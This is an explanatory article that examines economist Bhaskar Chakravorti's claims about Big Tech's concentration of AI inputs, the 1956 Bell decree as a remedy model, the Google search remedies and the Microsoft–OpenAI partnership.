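# Bhaskar Chakravorti on the concentration of AI power in big technology firms

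## The 2021 argument: a few firms hold the money, data, cloud and talent

Bhaskar Chakravorti is an economist who writes about technology and its effects on business and society. He is dean of global business at the Fletcher School, the school of international affairs at Tufts University in Massachusetts, and chairs its research program Digital Planet, which studies the effects of digital technology in 125 countries. He has a doctorate in economics from the University of Rochester. Before Fletcher, he was a game theorist at Bellcore, a telephone research company that grew out of Bell Labs, then a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, and he taught innovation at Harvard. He criticizes the large technology firms, but his official Fletcher School biography, *Bhaskar Chakravorti*, lists Microsoft among the funders of his research, along with Mastercard and the Gates and Rockefeller foundations.

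Since 2021, Chakravorti has argued that a few Big Tech firms control the inputs of AI and, through them, the purposes that AI serves. By "Big Tech" he means Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook (now Meta) and Apple. Much of his argument depends on market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market or of something that a market needs. Concentration differs from monopoly power, which is the ability to raise prices or shut out rivals without losing customers. A market can be concentrated without any firm having monopoly power, especially where barriers to entry (the costs and scarcities that keep new firms out) are low. Antitrust, the American body of law against monopolies and anticompetitive mergers, deals with power and conduct, so a high market share alone does not decide a case. "Compute" means the chips and data-center capacity that train and run AI models, and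 a cloud provider rents out computing capacity over the internet.

Chakravorti made the case twice in the summer of 2021, when the Biden administration was challenging the large firms over search, social media, app stores and online retail. WIRED published the first article, *Biden’s ‘Antitrust Revolution’ Overlooks AI—at Americans’ Peril* (Chakravorti, 2021), on July 27. Foreign Policy published the second, *Big Tech’s Stranglehold on Artificial Intelligence Must Be Regulated*, most likely in August, since Digital Planet's August newsletter lists only the WIRED piece and its October newsletter lists the later one. In both, he argued that officials were fighting over markets that were already settled while the AI market was still open to influence. He wanted them to use their pending cases as leverage to open up the firms' AI patents and data.

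### Spending and acquisitions

In Foreign Policy, Chakravorti wrote that the five firms, together with Chinese companies such as Baidu, spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI research, development and acquisitions in 2016, out of a worldwide $26 billion to $39 billion. The figures come from a 2017 discussion paper by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of his former employer. According to Constellation Research's *McKinsey’s State Of Machine Learning And AI, 2017* (2017), 90% of the giants' money went to research, development and deployment, and 10% to buying companies. That is roughly $18 billion to $27 billion spent in-house and $2 billion to $3 billion on acquisitions.

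The worldwide total includes the giants' own spending, so the low estimate belongs with the low total and the high estimate with the high total. Both pairings (20/26 and 30/39) give a share of about 77%. In the WIRED article, however, Chakravorti put the share at two dollars in every three, or 67%, and did not explain the difference. The McKinsey study also reports that US-based companies received 66% of all AI investment in 2016, and China 17%. He may have had that 66% in mind, but this is a guess, and the figure measures investment by country rather than its concentration in a few firms.

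A bigger problem is that both versions count Chinese firms, and in WIRED Chakravorti even put Alibaba in a list of American ones. American antitrust officials have no authority over Baidu's research budget, and Baidu's spending is, if anything, a sign that Google has competition. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made this objection on August 5, 2021 in *Antitrust Regulators Should Not Fear “Big AI”*, a reply to the WIRED piece. He also pointed out that the data were five years old. But Castro's own figure, that US companies made 64% of global private AI investment in 2019, is a national total. Neither he nor Chakravorti gave the five American firms' share of AI spending, which is the number needed to resolve the dispute.

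Whoever pays for research chooses its subjects, and this matters most when nobody else can fund different subjects on a similar scale. Chakravorti cited estimates of $6 billion a year for federal AI research and $3 billion for outside contracts, and said the firms' spending dwarfed these sums. "Dwarfed" is a slight overstatement, since $9 billion is between 30% and 45% of McKinsey's figure for the giants' spending in 2016, but it is about right for universities. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defense academic AI research in 2021, and Google spent that much on DeepMind, its London AI lab, alone. Industry's models that year were on average 29 times larger than academic ones.

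Chakravorti acknowledged that acquisitions are the smaller part of the budget, but he thought the firms had cornered the market for AI startups. Google had bought at least 30 AI companies since 2007, more than any of its peers. One was DeepMind, which it bought for $600 million in 2014 (Hao, 2021, *Inside the fight to reclaim AI from Big Tech's control*). In Chakravorti's account, the buyer often acquires a startup early, then folds the startup's product into its own, or takes the intellectual property off the market and moves the staff to other work. This removes possible rivals, with their own ideas of what AI is for, before they have had time to develop.

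This is plausible, but 30 purchases in fourteen years is about two a year, and he gave no count of the AI startups that Google did not buy. Castro argued that purchases also encourage startups, because the prospect of a sale to a large firm is one of the main reasons investors fund them, so a ban could leave fewer of them. On patents, Chakravorti wrote only that the giants were among the top holders. Castro reported that the top 30 US companies held 29% of the AI patents granted between 1976 and 2018, and that banks such as Capital One were among the leading recipients in recent years.

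### Data and cloud services

Chakravorti wrote, without giving a figure, that the firms' dominance in search, social media, online retail and app stores gives them near-monopolies on user data. The reasoning is that AI models learn from examples, and a company that records billions of searches or purchases has examples that a newcomer cannot buy. Its models therefore predict behavior better, which attracts more users and advertisers, and the users generate more data. According to Hao, Google took in more than $140 billion from advertising in 2020 and Facebook took in $84 billion, and both use AI to target ads.

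The claim is strongest for what he called "key behavioral areas", meaning what people click, watch and buy. It is weaker for tasks that use data held in hospitals, factories or scientific archives, and weaker still for language models. OpenAI owned no search engine or social network, and it trained GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, mostly on text from the public web. But it relied on Microsoft for the large amount of compute it needed.

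Chakravorti expected Google, Microsoft and Amazon, along with their Chinese counterparts, to soon become the main suppliers of AI to everyone else through the cloud. A hospital or bank that cannot build its own models rents them and has to accept the provider's tools, prices and terms. As evidence, he cited a forecast that put AI rented as a service at $2 billion, growing at 34% a year. At that rate the industry would reach about $8.6 billion after five years, but the forecast does not show how many firms would share it.

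There is now a better measure. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which antitrust agencies use, is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares of a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated 1,410 for cloud services and about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, the most capable ones. Those scores are equivalent to about seven equal-sized firms in cloud and nine in models. Scores were much higher further up the supply chain, at 8,100 for the advanced packaging of AI chips and 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips. Chakravorti mentioned chips in neither article, so if Akimitsu is right,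 he missed the most concentrated part of the supply chain.

The index does not refute his argument about the cloud, though, because it scores each layer separately, and he argued that the same few firms appear in several layers at once. It also does not measure how hard it is for customers to leave a provider. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, emphasizes that a rival product is little help to a public agency or small firm that cannot practically switch to it. It also acknowledges that large providers make advanced AI widely available, which was also true of the cloud in 2021.

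### Staff

In the two articles, Chakravorti wrote that the median number of AI employees was about 18,000 at the top five employers (the Big Tech five) and about 2,500 at the firms ranked six to 24. Neither article defines "AI employee". He attributed the figures to Digital Planet research, which he called "soon-to-be-released" in the Foreign Policy version. The team's closest published study, *50 Global Hubs for Top AI Talent* by Chakravorti, Bhalla and colleagues, ranks cities and does not contain the medians.

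The count depends heavily on the definition of AI talent. In *AI Talent Wars*, Aura, a workforce data company, counted only "AI engineers" and found just over 4,200 at Microsoft, over 3,800 at Apple and over 3,300 at Meta in late 2024. Each figure is less than a quarter of Chakravorti's median, even though Aura's count came more than three years later, after a hiring boom. He must have counted a much broader group, perhaps everyone with some AI skill in their job profile.

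Even if the medians are right, they do not by themselves show a monopoly on talent. The median of the top five firms is the headcount of the third-largest employer, and the median of the next nineteen is that of the fifteenth, so the third had about seven times as many AI staff as the fifteenth. Market shares require totals, which medians do not provide. As a rough estimate, if every firm had its group's median, the top five would employ 90,000 people and the other nineteen 47,500, giving the five 65% of the total. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index would then be about 920, roughly half the "highly concentrated" threshold, and counting startups, universities and smaller companies would lower it further. The real figure could be higher if one or two of the five employed far more than 18,000.

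Even a high score would not show market power. For that, one would want evidence that AI workers have nowhere else to go, or that the large firms hold their pay down or stop rivals from hiring them. Castro made the same point, arguing that successful companies hire skilled people and that there was no sign of widespread predatory hiring. Independent data suggest that Google's parent, Alphabet, hired the most AI talent but that many other companies hired it too. *The non-tech companies hiring PhDs from elite AI programs*, published by Quartz, used Georgetown University data on 1,126 people who had finished doctorates at the top 20 American AI programs since 2014 and joined publicly traded companies. Alphabet had hired 290 of them, about a quarter, but well over a third had gone to companies outside software and internet, including carmakers, retailers and magazine publishers. An earlier study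 by the startup Diffbot had reached a similar conclusion, as Axios reported in *AI talent is not monopolized quite yet* (2018).

### From control of inputs to control of direction

Chakravorti was mainly worried about who chooses what AI gets used for. His case does not depend entirely on legal monopoly, because five firms can choose badly while competing hard with one another. His first reason for expecting bad choices is the firms' motives. Google and Facebook depend on advertising, so they gain from AI that promotes whatever draws attention, as misinformation often does. Apple sells devices and will favor AI that makes them stand out. In the WIRED article he matched research to business: language, image and speech recognition at Google, and logistics, robotics and speech at Amazon. He granted that much of this work would do some good, but he was concerned about the work that nobody funds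 because it fits no large firm's business.

His second reason is that very large companies make very large bets, and the failures use up resources that could have gone to many smaller projects. Both articles use the example of Watson, which IBM promoted as a decision tool for medicine and other fields but which fell short of IBM's claims. IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson Health business in January 2022, so he was right about the failure. But Watson is an odd example, because IBM is not one of his five firms, and its experience shows that a rich company with a famous product could spend heavily on AI without gaining control of it. He also didn't name a project that went unfunded because of Watson, and IBM's shareholders would not otherwise have paid for AI in schools.

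In Foreign Policy, he also listed Amazon's and Alphabet's driverless cars as disappointments. That judgment came too early, since Alphabet's Waymo now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. A large investment that looks wasted after ten years may just be slow to pay off, and few smaller investors could have waited that long.

The argument that big firms crowd out other work is more convincing for talent than for money, because training a researcher takes years and one who works on ad targeting isn't available to work on crop disease. According to *Silicon Sovereigns*, about 20% of new AI PhDs went into industry two decades ago and around 70% do now, while the number of AI faculty has barely grown since 2006.

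Chakravorti himself raised the hardest case for the argument from motive. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for almost every protein in the human body, as part of a free database of more than 350,000 structures. Its program, AlphaFold, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Determining that shape in a laboratory can take months. This work doesn't sell advertising, and it didn't depend on Google's user data, since AlphaFold was trained largely on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists had built up over decades. Chakravorti welcomed the release, but he worried that the benefits depended on Google's decision to share and that nobody outside Alphabet knew whether its own life-science companies had seen the structures first.

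Events since then have supported both the welcome and the worry. In November 2021, a few months after the articles, Alphabet announced Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company built on DeepMind's work and led by DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. DeepMind kept sharing its results at first, and in 2022 it expanded the free database to more than 200 million structures. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. But when the two companies published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, they withheld the code and offered outsiders a website with limits on use and a ban on commercial work. Scientists protested, and DeepMind released the code six months after publication, again for non-commercial use only. Isomorphic could use the system to develop drugs and its competitors could not, which is close to what Chakravorti had feared. The restriction did not hold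 the field back for long, because in November 2024 researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a model of comparable accuracy that anyone may use, including drug companies.

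## The 1956 Bell decree as a model for opening up AI

Google chose to give away its protein structures, but Chakravorti did not want access to AI to depend on such choices. His two articles propose overlapping remedies. The WIRED version, which Digital Planet reposted, has four steps. The first is mainly for antitrust authorities to act before a market settles, because early moves in technology are hard to reverse once a firm has grown large. He wanted officials to think through bad outcomes in advance, such as "algorithmic poverty", in which people supply data for free to train systems that take over their paid work.

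His second step is to steer research with money. Taxes, tax credits, subsidies and grants from agencies such as the National Science Foundation would favor AI that helps society, for example by speeding up science, over AI that spreads misinformation. He thought the tax code already rewarded excessive automation by taxing labor heavily and capital lightly. The third step is closer review of startup purchases. In a 2021 executive order on competition, President Biden told agencies to pay particular attention to purchases of "nascent competitors", a focus Chakravorti considered too narrow. By his count, Google had made 81 purchases in areas where the target might have become a competitor, and 187 in areas entirely new to Google.

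The fourth step is a "creative commons" for AI research. The large firms would pool anonymized user data under a new data protection agency, open up their machine-learning tools, and license their intellectual property. His examples are weaker than the idea. Google released TensorFlow, its software for building AI models, in 2015 without a regulator forcing it to, but kept its data and data centers to itself. He also cites India's account aggregators, which gather a person's financial records and, with the person's consent, pass them to a bank or lender. This helps the person get a loan but doesn't give AI developers a shared pool of data.

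The Foreign Policy article also proposes more public investment in AI, without naming an amount, and a formal regulatory framework to protect privacy and prevent harmful uses. At the time, federal agencies had mostly issued guidance.

### Trading a breakup for access

The central proposal in both articles is that the government settle the monopoly cases it has pending, or nearly ready, against several of the large firms. Each company would stay whole and, in exchange, open its AI patents, data or platforms to others. Settling would spare both sides years of litigation that could end in a breakup for the company or a loss for the government. A judge would review the terms and enter them as a consent decree, a court order that the company has agreed to. If the company broke the terms, the government could go back to court.

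In a settlement, a company can agree to more than a judge could impose after a trial. A judge can only order remedies that fit the violation, and none of these cases accused a company of monopolizing AI. But the terms of a settlement still have to fall within the general scope of the government's complaint, and AI patents would be hard to fit into a case about search defaults.

A company will also give up more if it fears a trial. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, the federal agencies have now failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still ahead. A company that expects to remain intact after a trial has little reason to hand over its AI patents to avoid one.

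Chakravorti admitted a tension in his plan, writing in Foreign Policy that policymakers "must ultimately rely on the same companies" to lead AI development, given their scale, technical knowledge and market access. That reliance helps explain why he preferred a settlement like Bell's to a breakup. It also limits how hard regulators could push, since terms harsh enough to weaken the firms could also weaken the research he expects from them.

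### What the Bell decree did

The Bell System was the AT&T group that ran most American telephones. In 1949 the government sued to break it up, alleging that it monopolized telephone equipment. Its local telephone companies bought exclusively from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, and it refused to license patents to competitors. The 1956 decree left the group intact but required it to license its existing patents for free. Bell also had to license future patents, but could charge a reasonable royalty. The decree also barred Bell from every industry except telecommunications, a condition that neither of Chakravorti's articles mentions. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted 7,820 patents that became free to license, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. Most came from Bell Labs, the group's research arm.

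In WIRED, Chakravorti incorrectly wrote that the decree led to "the transistor, the solar cell, and the laser". Bell Labs scientists built the first transistor in 1947 and announced their solar cell in 1954, so the 1956 decree could spread these inventions but not cause them. The laser came later, but Bell patented it after the decree, so that patent was not among those the decree made free. A researcher at another company, Hughes, built the first working laser in 1960. Watzinger and colleagues list the same three inventions, in the same order, as achievements of Bell Labs in their column. Chakravorti may have turned their description of the laboratory into a claim about the decree.

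The transistor does support his idea of leverage in another way. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said that the 1949 lawsuit allowed the independent chip industry to start. He also directly linked Bell's liberal licensing to the departure of scientists such as Gordon Teal and William Shockley to work on transistors elsewhere. Bell was already selling transistor licenses in 1952, and both men left before the decree. If Moore was right, the pending case loosened Bell's hold on the technology years before the decree settled it.

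The best evidence on the decree itself is the full version of the economists' study, which Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) published under the same title. The economists matched Bell patents with similar patents from other owners and compared how often later patents cited each group. They used the matched patents to estimate what would have happened to Bell's without the decree. Citations change as patents age and industries grow, so simply counting citations to Bell's patents before and after 1956 would have shown little.

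In the first five years, other companies' citations to Bell patents rose by 17%, or about 1,000 citations. That is a modest increase of roughly one citation for every eight patents, although the economists estimated that the resulting patents were worth up to $5.7 billion. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. The economists also found that patenting rose by 25% in fields with free Bell patents relative to similar fields without them. The rise continued after the first five years. So there is fairly good evidence for the more cautious claim in Foreign Policy that the decree led to a burst of innovation in several sectors.

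But almost none of the gain came in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. A competitor could now use Bell's patents to make a telephone but had almost nobody to sell it to, because Bell's local companies went on buying from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. Bell controlled neither the customers nor the products in other industries, where 58% of its patents had their main use. The government sued again in 1974, and that case ended with Bell's breakup in 1984.

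### Patents compared with data, compute and staff

If the five firms had signed a similar decree in 2021 and licensed all their AI patents, startups would have been safer from lawsuits but probably not much more capable. A patent is a public document, so a license gives permission to use a method that anyone can already read about. Google researchers published the transformer, the most important design in language models, in 2017. OpenAI built its models on it but still needed Microsoft for compute. Much of the other valuable knowledge, such as how a company prepares its training data, is kept as a trade secret rather than patented.

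Compute is harder to share than patents. Any number of companies can use the same patented method at once, but a chip that is training one company's model is not available to another. A decree could require cloud providers to rent out capacity on equal terms, but someone would have to set the price and decide who waits when chips run short. That is closer to regulating an electric utility than to licensing patents. Staff are even harder to share, since a court cannot order a researcher to work for a startup. But it can forbid agreements that stop researchers from leaving, and Moore's account suggests that departures from Bell mattered.

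Data is somewhere in between. Sharing it doesn't use it up, but it goes out of date and often contains private information. Trained models may be the nearest equivalent to Bell's patents. When a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, known as releasing an open-weight model, others can copy and adapt it without paying for the original training. Chakravorti asked for access to data, platforms and products as well as patents, so his proposal could include trained models. He did not say which kind of access mattered most.

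The telecommunications result is a bigger problem for him than the difference in inputs. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI through their own cloud services and, in Google's case, its browser and phone software, so their position in AI is closer to Bell's in telephones than in solar cells. A startup with free access to their patents might still need them to reach its customers. A close copy of the Bell decree would also keep the firms out of some markets, for example by barring Google from selling AI for medicine. That would be hard to reconcile with relying on Google to lead AI development.

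### The Google search case

The closest modern test is the search case that the Justice Department and a group of states filed against Google in October 2020, which went to trial instead of settling. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly through exclusive agreements with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers. His September 2025 remedies ruling, *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share data. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and allowed it to keep paying for default placement.

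The argument for sharing data is that search engines improve with data from their users. In a week's sample of 3.7 million search phrases, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Microsoft's Bing. Witnesses said that a newcomer could, in the short to medium term, build an index (a database of web pages) that answers 80% of queries. The rest are rare queries that call for obscure sources, and Google receives far more of them than anyone else.

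The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) sets out what Google has to provide:

- **Index data:** the address of every page in its web index, with the times when Google first saw it and last visited it, a spam score and a flag for device type. Competitors get this once and still have to collect the pages' contents themselves.
- **User data:** the records of queries and clicks behind two of its ranking systems, Glue and RankEmbed, at least twice and with privacy safeguards.
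- **Search results:** finished results for five years, on terms no worse than other customers get. In the first year these can cover up to 40% of a competitor's US queries, and the share then declines.

Google may charge only its own costs for the two kinds of data. It keeps its algorithms, ranking signals and trade secrets, so this judgment, unlike the Bell decree, opens up data but not intellectual property.

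Only a "Qualified Competitor" can get any of this. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) requires such a company to meet data security standards, pose no national security risk, and show every year that it plans to compete in or with the search or search advertising market. It names Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI as companies that should have no trouble requalifying. Qualified competitors may use the data only for search engines, search ads and AI products, and may not pass it on without permission. A university that wanted to study disease outbreaks through search queries would get nothing, so the arrangement is far from Chakravorti's commons. If Microsoft is among the main beneficiaries, some of the power will just move from one of his five firms to another.

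AI companies qualify because chatbots now answer many of the questions people used to type into search engines, and Mehta did not want Google to extend its dominance into AI. But he refused to make Google share the data that trains its Gemini models. Google does not use search clicks in the first stage of training them, and he found no sign that such data had made its AI products better than others. He called the AI market highly competitive, and cited OpenAI's estimate that it held about 85% of the US market in December 2024. For chatbots at least, this counts against the 2021 claim that control of user data leads to control of AI.

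Google's economist, Kevin Murphy, objected that a company will innovate less if it must keep handing the results to competitors. The 17% increase after the Bell decree isn't evidence against this, because it covers only other companies' patents. In response to the objection, Mehta cut back the datasets and the number of disclosures, but he thought competition in AI would force Google to keep investing in search anyway.

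The remedies have moved slowly. Most of the judgment took effect in February 2026, but in May Mehta found that the data sharing was still months away and rejected Google's request to pause it. He required 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has since complained to the court that the enforcers' proposed measures go beyond the court's order. Google is also fighting a similar order in Europe, on privacy grounds that did not arise with Bell's patents. It argues that it would have to share people's search histories without sufficient anonymization, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*.

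Both sides have appealed in the US. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July that the government and the states want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing search ad revenue with Apple and others. Google wants the whole judgment reversed. In its brief, it also challenges the AI provisions separately, arguing that generative AI products did not exist at the time of the challenged conduct and that nobody says Google monopolizes them, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If Google wins only on the AI provisions, DuckDuckGo could still get the data, but companies that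 offer only a chatbot could not.

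## Microsoft, OpenAI and the risk that regulation helps the largest firms

In 2021 Chakravorti was worried about large firms buying startups. By the end of 2023, the most important AI deals were investments rather than acquisitions. Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Amazon and Google had invested in its rival Anthropic. In *What if Regulation Makes the AI Monopoly Worse?* (Foreign Policy, January 25, 2024), Chakravorti argued that power had consolidated even without buyouts.

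Chakravorti divided the AI world into accelerationists, who want to build quickly; doomers, who warn of AI's dangers; and regulators. The accelerationists seemed to have won 2023, he wrote, because a handful of the largest firms were investing in the hottest startups and rushing out products. Regulators were chasing them "with uncharacteristic agility". President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and European negotiators had agreed on the EU's AI Act in December. He worried that new rules might add to the market power of the firms they targeted.

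Foreign Policy's roundup of its 2024 articles, *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, gives two reasons from Chakravorti's piece why regulation could favor the largest firms. Countries were writing AI rules separately, and small companies lack the resources to comply with many different laws. The rules also often require red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. This is expensive and takes expertise that startups rarely have.

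Chakravorti still wanted regulation. Sumability's *2023* lists his remedies as support for open-source models, niche models and new infrastructure suppliers; public investment; and compulsory licensing of intellectual property. It is an automated summary, so it is unreliable on details, but if it is right, he still supported the licensing idea from his 2021 articles.

### Influence without a takeover

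In a lab partnership, a large firm gives an AI lab money or compute and gets a stake, revenue, cloud business or access to models in return. The most detailed public account of these deals is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator. Based on public reports, it puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion.

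Much of that money returns to the investor, because the contracts require the lab to spend a large portion of it on the investor's own cloud. The staff call this "circular spending". Suppose, with invented figures, that a cloud provider invests $10 billion and the lab has to spend $7 billion of it on the provider's servers. The provider gets a stake for its $10 billion, $7 billion in new sales, and a large customer for data centers it was building anyway. Its net outlay is $3 billion plus the cost of running the servers, and an ordinary investor can't get those terms.

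The lab gets discounted compute and a way to reach the provider's customers. The provider can put the lab's models into its own products and see technical and financial information that other companies can't, including customer usage and revenue. The provider may also be developing competing models. Moving to another cloud means breaking a contract and rebuilding software, so the lab's dependence tends to grow even if the provider never tells it what to do.

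In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who followed. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back with a largely new board. The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga* argues that Microsoft used its infrastructure and exclusive contracts to gain more control without the legal consequences of a takeover. The staff's threat probably mattered at least as much, but it was credible because Microsoft had the money, the compute and a license to OpenAI's technology.

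The terms have since changed twice. Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Several terms of that agreement depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. An expert panel was to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI. Microsoft (2026) announced looser terms in April 2026.

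| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's stake | About 27%, valued at about $135 billion | Remains a major shareholder |
| License to models and products | Runs through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Runs through 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Access for outside developers mostly on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, until AGI | Any cloud, though products normally launch first on Azure |
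| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a cap |
| Compute | OpenAI commits to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services; Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |

index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity* puts the percentage at 20% and reports that Amazon had agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. According to press reports cited by Quartz (2026), Microsoft considered suing Amazon and OpenAI because it thought their cloud agreement might violate its exclusive rights. The April agreement settled the matter largely in OpenAI's favor, which could not have happened if Microsoft fully controlled OpenAI.

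Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI has grown even as its contractual rights have shrunk. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and that OpenAI owed it another $6 billion at the end of that year. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that the revenue was $10 billion in the next quarter, which was about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than its revenue from Xbox or from search and advertising. That is about two-thirds more than the previous year's quarterly average. Microsoft does not disclose how much of this revenue is profit.

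The dependence now runs in both directions. In early December 2026, Microsoft's shares fell more than 3% after a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stalled below its internal target, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets* (2026). But when OpenAI wanted an alternative to Microsoft, it went to Amazon, another of the five firms in Chakravorti's argument. Anthropic similarly added Microsoft as an investor in November 2025 and committed to buying $30 billion of Azure capacity, on top of its deals with Amazon and Google. Having three suppliers gives a lab more bargaining power than having one, but all three of these suppliers are among Chakravorti's five firms.

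### What the competition authorities decided

The FTC staff identified three risks. A cloud provider might limit other labs' access to compute or engineers, its partner might find it too costly to leave, and the provider might learn things from the partner that competitors can't. The staff did not find that any of these had happened. They looked at only three partnerships, used company information only up to September 2024, and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

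Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, went further in the FTC press release, saying the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive startups of key inputs. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the report only in part and emphasized AI's promise for innovation, growth and productivity. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined his statement. Three days later, President Trump made Ferguson chair. The report is good evidence of what the contracts contain, but it doesn't show that any startup was refused compute because of them.

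Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to answer a narrower question, whether Microsoft's deal with OpenAI counted as a merger. It asked for comments in December 2023, formally launched an inquiry on March 4, 2025, and closed it the next day, according to *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). Under British law, the CMA can review a deal when a firm moves from one level of control over a company to a higher one. The lowest level is "material influence" over the company's policy. The CMA decided that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained "de facto control", meaning control in practice without a majority of the shares.

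Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, warned that the decision was about jurisdiction and did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. He also said the authority had taken recent changes to the deal into account. *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry*, an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, notes that important terms changed during the investigation. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft gave up being OpenAI's only cloud supplier. The inquiry may therefore have reduced Microsoft's influence even though the CMA never issued an order.

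This was the last of five British merger inquiries into AI partnerships, according to Weil, another law firm. In one of the others, Microsoft had hired most of the staff of Inflection, a small AI lab, and licensed its models. The CMA found that it had jurisdiction to review this as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. So British law can cover a deal in which no shares change hands, but it is harder to apply to a partner that gradually gains a great deal of influence.

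### Whether strong labs refute the thesis

The word "monopoly" in Chakravorti's title has some support in economics. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve the market more cheaply than two. Training a model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs relatively little, so a firm with more customers can spread the training cost over more sales, charge less and attract still more customers. In a later paper, Korinek and Vipra acknowledged fierce competition among the leading developers, but thought the market could still tip toward one of them, or that firms could use control of one layer of the industry, such as the cloud, to gain an advantage in another.

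No single company dominates the market so far. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rival Google at the frontier, and Chinese open-weight models are some months behind. A model loses much of its value when a competitor releases a better one, so the leader has to keep paying to train new ones. Running the models is also expensive, and a company that serves a billion users needs far more chips than one that serves a million, which weakens the comparison with a natural monopoly such as a water network.

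The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* describes a market of entry, rivalry and experimentation, with OpenAI leading among consumers and Anthropic apparently ahead in services for businesses. It calls Google and Microsoft serious contenders but "hardly inevitable winners". In the Minnesota Law Review's online supplement, Goldstein and Salib (2026) add that labs now compete mainly to build virtual environments in which models learn by doing, rather than to collect the most training data. That is another reason to doubt Chakravorti's 2021 emphasis on user data, although training in such environments takes a lot of compute. They also argue that some market power might be good for AI, pointing to an industry that is highly innovative with only a few players. This is a fair reply to a complaint about slow progress, but Chakravorti is concerned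 with who chooses the direction of AI.

Holding money, data, cloud services and talent has not been enough to produce the best models, which is a problem for his 2021 thesis. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Apple have these inputs, but none has models as strong as Google's. The two labs that caught up with Google started with neither a cloud business nor a social network.

In *The Rulers*, the economist Cecilia Rikap argues that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate networks of startups, suppliers and research institutes without owning them, and that knowledge flows one way, to the cloud firms. Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 26* (2026), which summarizes the book, applies her argument to Anthropic, whose business depends heavily on all three. "One way" seems too strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic also learned a great deal from research that Google published. But Microsoft's license to OpenAI's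 models through 2032 fits Rikap's description well.

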